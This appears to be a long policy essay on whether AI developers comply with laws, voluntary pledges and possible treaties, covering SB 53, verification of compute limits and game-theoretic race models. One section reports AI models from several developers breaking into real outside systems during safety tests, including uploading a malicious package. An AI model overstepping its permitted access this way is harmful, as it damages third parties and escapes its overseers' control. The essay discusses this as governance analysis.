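California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. It has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53* that the law's heavier requirements fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers.

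The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a company violates its own framework. For a company just above the revenue limit, that is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. If such a company could earn an extra $10 million by skipping a test and releasing a model early, it would make money even if it were certain to pay the fine. The damage to its reputation might still deter it from skipping the test.

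Holding companies to their own frameworks also rewards vague commitments. Suppose one company promises to have outsiders test every model for a month before release, and another promises only to consider outside testing. If both allow two weeks of outside testing, only the first has broken its framework. A regulator that counted violations would judge the company that promised less to be the better behaved. Stelling and colleagues add that what legally counts as a violation remains unclear.

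Shortly after the first anniversary of California's SB 53, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a long assessment of the law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way of producing evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies gain some power to verify what the companies say. Singer and colleagues consider the law a critical first step, but they think California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, better information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

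Their report advises on how to implement the law but doesn't give the share of developers that obeyed it. Some contributors have moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One member of the writing group now works at Anthropic, another at the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a brief by an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, is more critical of SB 53's verification. It argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and would have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The two assessments are compatible, since a state can have the power to investigate false statements but no inspectors to notice them. If so, a low number of recorded violations would be weak evidence of compliance.

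New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and both take effect in January 2027. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Those audits could provide the first regular evidence of whether large developers follow their own frameworks.

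### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The US federal government has continued to rely on voluntary pledges. On 29 September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

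The major AI developers that signed a safety agreement with the White House promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also promised outside assessments and an independent board committee to review progress. Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start.

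The one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier AI states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks said existing laws would punish negligent companies, but safety advocates pointed out that those laws apply only after damage has occurred. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered the commitment in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but said it left questions open.

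The original text also gave no dates, so a company that had done nothing by November could say it was still preparing. The government's AI task force addressed this at a meeting with the six companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027.

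The board review is a weaker promise. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that each company "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

As of early December 2026, nobody can yet say whether the companies have complied. By January it should be possible to check whether each one has hired an auditor, but that won't show whether its controls work. Much will depend on whom the auditors answer to. Congressman Ro Khanna wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, although her firm sells accredited assessments and could gain from stricter requirements.

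Companies have meanwhile continued to sign new pledges, though signing a pledge does not show that a company complies with it. LaCasse (2026), in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft have agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles", which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland.

### Break-ins during safety tests

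The promise to stop models from hacking into other systems followed several incidents in which they had done so. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

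If Anthropic had been bound by a rule that no model may enter outside systems without permission, it would have broken the rule by accident, since nobody at the company had decided to attack anyone. Anthropic had ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's index a few weeks earlier, so even a developer with comparatively good policies can fail in this way.

Anthropic judged that, apart from the misconfiguration, the models had behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The incidents resulted partly from an accident and partly from an inability. A company can fix a network setting quickly, but no developer yet has a reliable way to make a model cautious in every situation.

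A lack of intent shouldn't end an investigation. In July, OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a New York Times report that Duball summarises, OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. If so, managers could have done more to prevent the attack, even if nobody intended it. The plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI argue that the company can't use its models' autonomy as an excuse.

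Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September. Four rivals had similar failures in one summer, and dishonesty is unlikely to explain all of them. The companies may have faced the same technical problem or the same pressure to test quickly, and outsiders rely heavily on the companies' own accounts to tell which.

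### Why parties fail to comply

Scholars of international law had a similar argument about states long before these incidents. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally intend to keep the treaties they join. Governments negotiate terms that suit them, and their officials then tend to follow the rules routinely. When states fail, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to carry it out, or the changes it requires take time. The Chayeses therefore preferred clarification, transparency and technical help to sanctions, which they thought costly and rarely effective.

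In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that states generally complied with treaties and that punishment was rare, but thought this might only show that most treaties required little. They defined the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement gives each party more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment.

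Suppose ten developers each plan two training runs a year above 10²⁶ operations, and none plans a run above 10²⁸. If a treaty sets the limit at 10²⁸, every developer complies, but it prevents no runs. If it sets the limit at 10²⁶ and only six developers obey, compliance falls to 60 percent, but the treaty prevents twelve of the twenty runs. A drafter who wanted the highest compliance rate would choose the 10²⁸ limit.

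The scores from the White House commitments fit this argument fairly well. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway, while only two showed that they shared information with governments. But some of the evidence fits the Chayeses' account. The commitments were so vague that trained scorers disagreed on a quarter of the cases, and a company that doesn't know what a promise requires may break it in good faith.

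States have failed to comply with older treaties both because they couldn't and because they chose not to. In 1995 Russia and several of its neighbours announced that they could not meet the Montreal Protocol's deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties agreed on a plan with them and arranged outside funding, and Russia stopped production at the end of 2000. The Soviet Union, by contrast, joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. Better technical assistance would only have made that programme more dangerous.

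Companies can break an international rule while their government remains formally committed to it. China had agreed to end production of the ozone-depleting chemical CFC-11 by 2010. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions had been rising since about 2012, and a year later Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities then tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again.

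Compliance can be high even when a rule is demanding. Ronald Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994) compares two rules against oil pollution from tankers. Crews often ignored limits on how much oil they could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone could catch them. A later rule required owners to install separate tanks for ballast water, which were expensive and brought no commercial benefit. Nearly all owners complied, because a tanker without the equipment could not get the certificates it needed to trade. The threat of losing business mattered, as Downs and colleagues would expect, but the rule also made breaches difficult to commit.

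A strict compute threshold would demand more of AI companies than any pledge they have made so far, because it would stop them from training models they want to train. The compliance rate of 53 or 60 percent under existing pledges is therefore a poor guide to how well parties would comply with such a treaty. Drafters should expect some honest failures, especially early on, and a few parties with strong reasons to cheat. Clearer definitions and technical help can reduce the honest failures, but dealing with cheating would require something closer to the tanker rule, perhaps making access to advanced chips depend on inspection.

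## Whether violations can be detected in time

A port inspector can see whether a tanker has separate ballast tanks, and can keep the ship in port until its owner installs them. AI inspectors, however, need to catch a forbidden model before its developer finishes training it. After that, anyone who holds the weights can copy them like any other file, and nobody can be sure of having deleted every copy.

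A fallback rule can prevent harm only if somebody notices the breach early enough. In 1988, Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, proposed that verification was good enough if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it. By this standard, an agreement can survive small breaches that nobody notices.

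The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into a bomb and aims to detect a diversion within roughly that time. Its goal is one month for separated plutonium and one year for low-enriched uranium.

Drafters of an AI agreement could start from the length of a training run. Suppose a forbidden run takes 100 days. If inspectors visit each data centre once a year on a random date, they have a 27 percent chance of arriving while the run is in progress. If they visit every 91 days, at least one visit will fall during the run, but it may not come until day 91. They would then have nine days to recognise the run and get it stopped. The MIRI draft gives an accused party five days to explain itself, which would take up more than half of that time.

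### Reassuring honest parties and stopping dishonest ones

Detection also helps keep willing parties in an agreement by easing the assurance problem. Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) and the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* both identify this problem in the competition over AI.

Fairly weak inspections can reassure willing parties. In the earlier example of the assurance problem, a developer complied only if it put the probability of its rival's compliance above two thirds, and it started at 60 percent. Suppose inspectors visit the rival and find nothing. They would detect a hidden run only 30 percent of the time, and they never raise a false alarm. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the rival is complying rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7), or about 68 percent, just above the two-thirds threshold.

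A rival that hid a training run would have had a 70 percent chance of evading the inspectors. The same inspectors might be able to sustain an agreement among willing developers but still be far too weak to stop a determined one from building a catastrophic model.

One remedy is to combine several checks. If six checks each had a 30 percent chance of finding the run, and they failed independently, at least one would find it 88 percent of the time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, including security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and whistleblower programmes. In practice the layers would be less independent, because one government would have authority over both the data centre and its staff.

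More checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose inspectors carry out 1,000 inspections, 950 of them at honest sites. If they catch 70 percent of the cheats but wrongly suspect 5 percent of the honest sites, they will raise 35 correct alarms and about 48 false ones. A government that treated every alarm as proof of cheating would be wrong more than half the time.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws lessons for AI from nuclear verification. It warns against worst-case thinking and describes definitions as tedious but critical. For example, a company might improve an existing model by having it practise millions of tasks. If a treaty doesn't say whether that counts as training a new model, two inspectors could agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it was a breach.

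### What the United States and China could check

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a study for the non-profit Safe AI Forum, Chinese and Western researchers examine how the United States and China might check on each other (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They draw on lessons from past cooperation and ask how governments can turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims". An inspector can't check a promise to train models responsibly, but could check a claim that a data centre performed fewer than 10²⁶ training operations in the last three months.

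Other claims may be checkable now or soon. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by a United Nations scientific advisory board, lists how much computing power a developer has, how it divides that power between training and running models, where the chips are, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed its testing procedures. These claims concern inputs and procedures, so a government could verify all of them and still not know whether the resulting model was safe.

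Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches, based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure, and consider them complementary.

Inspections are the most familiar kind of oversight. MIRI suggests that international inspectors could visit data centres to count chips, look for signs of tampering, audit security and install cameras. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is optimistic about such simple methods, especially if inspectors can also question employees. It compares carrying out an unapproved run to taking off in a plane without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison works only for data centres the inspectors know about, which is why many proposals begin with a register of them.

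The risk that inspectors will learn other secrets is a particular problem between the United States and China. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) mentions accusations of AI theft among the obstacles to cooperation. The Lowy Institute suggests giving some of the inspection work to countries without frontier developers, such as Australia, since they have no company to favour and no use for the secrets. It concedes that Beijing would not regard an American ally as neutral.

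Cryptographic proof could reduce this problem. Dong points out in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that a developer can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. The developer could also keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. But a proof about one training run doesn't show that there were no others, so somebody still has to account for the chips that run didn't use.

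Special equipment in data centres could help detect violations. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme in which governments would install narrow-purpose verification devices in their data centres and build a shared data centre, verified by all of them, to analyse confidential information. For instance, the devices might record samples of a data centre's work, and the shared centre might compare them with the owner's declaration and report only whether they matched. The paper concludes that governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology, though some would need major investment. It predicts that verification would be much harder for AI in mobile devices, such as weapons.

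Electricity use is a cruder signal. According to the Lowy Institute, early results suggest that patterns in power use can help distinguish AI training from other computing. Researchers have yet to test this at scale in working data centres.

Shih and colleagues accept that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and companies. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a blog post of 1 December by a self-described non-expert, argues that under a treaty signed today, governments that wanted to pause training would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites, because more advanced verification tools aren't ready. An idle data centre is fairly easy to verify because it uses little power and gives off little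 heat. Those tools would let the parties switch their data centres back on for permitted work, so their main effect may be to make an agreement cheaper to keep.

Panda therefore recommends starting the technical work before a political opportunity appears, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. The think tank IFP wants the US government to speed up development of verification technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that governments have to verify the compliance of domestic developers as well as foreign ones. They would need some of the same tools to do this at home.

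### Checks at several stages

Inspectors who miss a training run may still detect the violation later. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. A treaty that covered the whole process could require developers to report when they assembled a large cluster of chips, when they started training, and before they tested a model, used it internally or released it. An auditor who found a model with no matching training report would know that something had gone wrong.

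Later checks leave less time to respond, and some harm could occur before a public release, for example if a model escaped during testing. Later checks may also be less reliable. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Auditors can count chips more confidently than they can judge whether a finished model is dangerous. A careful drafter would put the strictest checks at the start of the process and use later checks to catch what the early ones missed.

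### Two weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it created no inspection body. A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. American officials suspected the cause, but the Soviet government blamed infected meat, and nobody had the right to send inspectors. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Other governments had therefore noticed signs of a breach within a year of the leak,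 but needed more than a decade to confirm it.

The Soviet biological weapons programme continued partly because officials lacked assurance that the United States was complying with the ban. Ken Alibek, a senior manager at Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the United States had a secret programme of its own until he toured American sites in 1991 and found none. Earlier visits might have removed that reason for continuing, although some Soviet leaders probably wanted the weapons anyway.

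The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires parties to declare their stockpiles and certain factories and to admit inspectors. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on disarmament, about 100 international civil servants enforce it. By 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. The organisation that employs them also supports peaceful uses of chemistry, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that an AI agreement could attract members with similar benefits.

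Even under this convention, inspectors have not caught every violation in time. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but left out part of its programme. Investigators later found that its forces had used chemical weapons after joining. Inspectors did report gaps in Syria's declaration for years, so other governments had better evidence than rumours. The convention lets any party demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another party's territory, but no party did so in the convention's first twenty-five years. A government may hesitate to use this right if it fears a false accusation or a demand in return.

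Comparing the two conventions doesn't clearly show whether inspections work, because biological weapons are also harder to inspect for. An article in War on the Rocks explains that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the building around it may contain valuable trade secrets. Negotiators tried to add an inspection system to the Biological Weapons Convention but failed in 2001, partly because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

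The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe the problem in terms of distinguishability and integration. If a weapon looks like a civilian product, inspectors have to examine it closely. If it is also integrated into ordinary industry, close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to weapons. War on the Rocks places frontier computing between the easy and hard cases for inspection. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is large enough for inspectors to find and count, but it can train a forbidden model one month and answer customers' questions the next.

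Governments can also lose inspections they already have. New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed up to eighteen on-site inspections a year. The two countries suspended them in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts. Perry World House doubts that governments can rebuild the treaty-based approach among three nuclear powers with unresolved disputes. Drafters of AI rules should therefore include a fallback for losing inspections as well as one for breaches that inspectors find.

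### Training runs that need fewer operations

Compute thresholds are attractive because inspectors can measure operations and count chips. But as training methods improve, a given capability takes less compute to reach, so inspectors have to watch for smaller training runs. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed falls threefold each year, which would make the run nine times smaller after two years. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a fall of about sixfold a year, which would make it about 36 times smaller over the same period.

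At the chip speeds given in the MIRI draft, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about 117 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to train an equally capable model in the same time.

| | Now | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 10,000 | 3,333 | 1,111 | 370 |
| Sixfold a year | 10,000 | 1,667 | 278 | 46 |

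With cooling, 10,000 H100s use about 14 megawatts, enough for a small town. The 278 chips would use about 0.4 megawatts, comparable to a large supermarket. Inspectors would then learn much less from satellites and electricity records.

If the developer kept using all 10,000 chips, the run would get shorter instead. After two years it would last 13 days at the threefold rate and about three days at the sixfold rate. Inspectors visiting every 91 days would have about a one-in-seven chance of arriving during the 13-day run. They might still find evidence of it afterwards, but the model would already exist. They would need continuous monitoring inside the data centre to stop such a run.

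Some existing thresholds may already be too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A treaty that applied only to models above 10²⁶ operations would not have covered them. California's SB 53 uses the same number but applies to developers, so a single larger model is enough to bring a company under the law. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high. Outsiders evidently can't work out the size of a training run from a model's abilities, so inspectors would need the developer's records or measurements from the data centre.

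The MIRI limit of 10²⁴ operations would last longer, but at the sixfold rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fall below it in about two and a half years.

Drafters could have the threshold fall automatically every year, but they would have to choose a rate. If they chose threefold and the true rate of progress was sixfold, the threshold would be four times too high after two years. If they chose sixfold and progress was slower, they would be inspecting many harmless projects. In either case, the threshold would eventually cover universities and ordinary companies, and governments would need far more inspectors.

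They could also add a second trigger, as the EU's AI Act does. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, but it also lets the Commission designate a model below that threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities. But a model usually has to exist before it can be designated for its capabilities, so this trigger gives the authorities less warning.

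The MIRI draft's restrictions on research into more efficient training would be harder to verify than a limit on chips, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms but calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Monitoring large clusters could therefore still reveal some of the experiments behind new methods, even after the final training runs have become small.

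### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Some breaches might never need detecting if AI systems refused to carry them out. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that governments use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that generally obey instructions but refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty.

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁴ operations, and an official tells a government AI agent to schedule a run of 5 × 10²⁴. The agent would check the instruction against the treaty and refuse. The breach would not occur, at least not through that agent, so inspectors would not have to detect the run before it finished. *Treaty-Following AI* calls this a "self-executing" commitment and presents it as a possible way to avoid intrusive monitoring and the exploitation of loopholes.

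The proposal depends on agents that can interpret a treaty correctly and reliably refuse to violate it. *Treaty-Following AI* points to the legal reasoning of frontier models and to developers' practice of training models to follow a written constitution or specification, but its claims are conditional on technical and legal feasibility. An agent also has to get the facts right. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its models discounted evidence that the outside systems they were entering were real. An agent that made a similar mistake could violate a treaty even if it interpreted the text correctly.

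Other governments would still have to verify that a state was using treaty-following agents and wasn't giving the forbidden work to other software or to people. They might find it easier to agree on tests of an agent's design than on monitoring everything a government does with it.

*Treaty-Following AI* covers only agents that states deploy, which leaves a larger gap for frontier AI because companies carry out most frontier training. Governments could require companies to use treaty-following agents as a condition of a licence, but would then have to check that they did.

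States would also need to agree on who interprets the treaty and who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. *Treaty-Following AI* considers the ordinary international rules of interpretation and special tribunals, and argues that the law should treat an agent's actions as those of the state that deployed it.

Fallback rules make a treaty harder to interpret. If one party's breach releases the others from a duty, an agent has to know whether a breach has occurred before it can tell what the treaty permits. Agents of two rival governments, each relying on its own side's intelligence, could both conclude that the other side broke the treaty first. A clause that let only an independent body declare a breach would give both agents the same answer.

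## What a rule does when some developers break it

Until inspectors find a breach and an independent body confirms it, the other developers keep following a rule that one has already broken. Some rules still do a lot of good when one developer breaks them. If nine of ten developers protect their model weights, thieves have one easy target instead of ten. But if nine of ten stop training more capable models, the tenth can still build one, now without competition. A rule that would be best if everyone followed it may therefore be a poor choice if one developer won't.

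### The theorem of the second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general version of this point, the theorem of the second best. Suppose the best possible outcome requires several conditions to be met together, and one of them cannot be met. The other conditions are then in general no longer desirable, even if we can still meet them.

A polluting factory with no competitors is a simple example. An efficient market needs competition, and it needs polluters to pay for the damage they do. A monopolist keeps its price high by producing less than competing firms would, so it also pollutes less. If the government can't make anybody pay for pollution, bringing in competitors will increase both output and pollution, and people may end up worse off than they were under the monopoly.

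An AI agreement could go wrong in the same way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete to be first. If all three published their findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and each would have reason to slow down to the pace that is best for them as a group. But published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. If a foreign rival used the findings and published nothing, the three labs might do better to keep some of their work secret.

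A second model, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), includes the foreign rival as a follower that is racing six months behind a leading country. The leader can impose a monthly ceiling on risk, or a lag on the models that its developers use for research. Either rule lowers the chance that the leader's own developers cause a catastrophe, but raises the overall chance of one. Both rules slow the leader late in the process, when models are already very capable and the follower can catch up.

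Lipsey and Lancaster's result holds "in general", which leaves room for exceptions, so it does not show that drafters should abandon every other rule once somebody breaks one. For example, a duty to report accidents is useful however many developers exceed the compute threshold, because the value of a report hardly depends on who obeys the threshold. The theorem also does not identify the best rule for partial compliance, so drafters have to work that out by estimating how the rules affect one another.

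People usually apply the second-best theorem to policies and institutions. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends it to the abstract principles that institutions are supposed to realise, so the theorem could also apply to what a treaty should aim for.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests a limit to the theorem. If we describe outcomes by what we value for its own sake, and more of each good thing is always better, perhaps the best outcome we can achieve is still the one closest to the ideal. But we value compliance with a compute threshold only as a means to avoiding catastrophes, so a treaty could depart further from the ideal rule and still bring us closer to the ideal outcome.

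### Rules that one defector can defeat

Economists distinguish goods that depend on the total of all contributions, such as cuts in pollution, from goods that depend on the weakest contribution, such as a flood wall. Water comes in at the wall's lowest section, however high the rest is.

Rules on protecting weights and reporting accidents are mostly like cuts in pollution, since each developer that complies removes some of the danger. A ban on publishing the weights of a dangerous model is more like the flood wall, because once one developer publishes them, anyone can copy them.

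A limit on training could still help when some developers break it, depending on the source of the danger. If every large run carries its own small risk of an accident, each run that developers give up makes the world safer. If the danger begins when any developer reaches a certain capability, it depends only on how far the most advanced developer gets.

Economic models of the AI race differ on this assumption. Gan adds up the hazards from three labs, in a scenario where racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one lab alone slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow down somewhat too, and the chance falls to 57 percent. If all three slow to that pace, it falls to 6 percent. One lab's restraint therefore achieves 27 percent of what a common rule would. (The 75 percent is an assumption, taken from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.)

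In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead model the risk as depending only on the more capable of two firms. If the firm that is behind stops completely, the risk stays the same unless the leader responds.

When a single developer can cause the harm, adding developers makes a breach more likely, even if each is fairly careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. For example, if five developers independently judge whether a model is safe to build, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one builds it.

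### Barrett's model of self-enforcing treaties

States can also weaken a rule by never joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked what treaties can achieve when no outside authority can enforce them. Barrett calls a treaty stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

A chapter from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, models ten identical countries that can cut pollution. Each country's net benefit is 10Q − 0.125q², where Q is the total cut by all ten and q is the country's own cut. Countries outside the group consider only their own benefit and cut 40 units each. Members choose the cuts that are best for the group as a whole, so each member cuts more as the group grows.

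| Members | Cut by each member | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 360 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – |

With all ten countries in the treaty, each gets 20,000, more than five times what it would get without a treaty. But a country that left would get 32,600, because the other nine would still make large cuts at their own expense. Members have a reason to leave until only three remain. Each of those three gets 4,600, exactly what it would get by leaving. Joining would reduce a fourth country's benefit from 6,200 to 5,600. The three-country treaty is therefore stable, but it achieves only about 12 percent of the possible gain from cooperation.

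When a country leaves, the remaining members punish it by cutting their own emissions less. The threat is credible because the smaller cuts are in their own interest, but in a large group it is too weak to keep any country in. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, stable treaties can have anywhere from no members to every country. In a large group, though, many countries join only when cooperation would achieve little. The literature review in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) still gives the standard result as two or three members, unless countries have an additional incentive to join.

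Frontier AI may be an easier case, because few states have frontier developers. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that cooperation is much harder to sustain among three or more countries than between two. If the numerical example had only two countries, both would join.

Leaving a treaty is less attractive if one outsider can defeat it. A country that leaves a pollution treaty still benefits from the cuts that others make, but if it leaves a halt on AI training and starts a race, the halt no longer protects anyone, including that country. A government that prefers a universal halt to winning the race therefore faces only the assurance problem, which is whether it can trust the others to comply.

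For treaties, Barrett recommends nearly the opposite order from Rawls's. The negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change concentrated on emission limits and gave little thought to enforcement. Barrett thinks they should have asked what kind of agreement they could enforce before setting the limits. Severe punishments usually also hurt the countries that impose them, so the threat may not be credible. Governments may then have to settle for a "second-best fallback", such as a treaty that every country joins but that requires less of each.

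In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) suggests addressing a problem through separate but linked agreements. Governments could do this for AI by putting weight protection, accident reports and training limits in separate treaties. If the treaty on training limits collapsed, the other two could survive.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013, published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the best-known model of how competition erodes safety in AI. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

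A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is "enmity", or how much the teams mind losing to one another. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 have promised each other full safety, and neither knows how capable anyone is. If one team secretly lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point, which raises its expected payoff by about 0.01. The extra risk of disaster lowers that payoff by only about 0.005, because it matters to the team only if it wins, which happens about half the time. The team therefore gains by breaking its promise, and its rival can make the same calculation. Both keep lowering their safety until each reaches 0.5, where disaster is as likely as success.

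With n teams, safety settles at μ/(en), capped at 1. Five teams with the same values of μ and e would have a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 percent chance of disaster. But two teams with an enmity of only 0.5 would keep their promise of full safety without any enforcement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model with an agreement to share the winner's profits, which should similarly make losing less painful.

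Information about rivals can make the race more dangerous. If our original two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. This result doesn't show that inspections would have the same effect, because the teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are, not whether they have kept a promise.

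Later authors disagree about whether the risk of a shared catastrophe gives developers a reason to stop. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), this risk cancels out of the decision because a developer suffers the catastrophe whether it or a rival causes it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is best whatever the other side does, partly because racing makes the other side more likely to race.

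In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show that whether developers stop racing can depend on how quickly they notice that a rival has stopped. In their model, each of two firms can stop permanently, and if the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. They don't race forever if each sees immediately when the other stops, but if they find out too slowly, both may keep going until disaster is certain.

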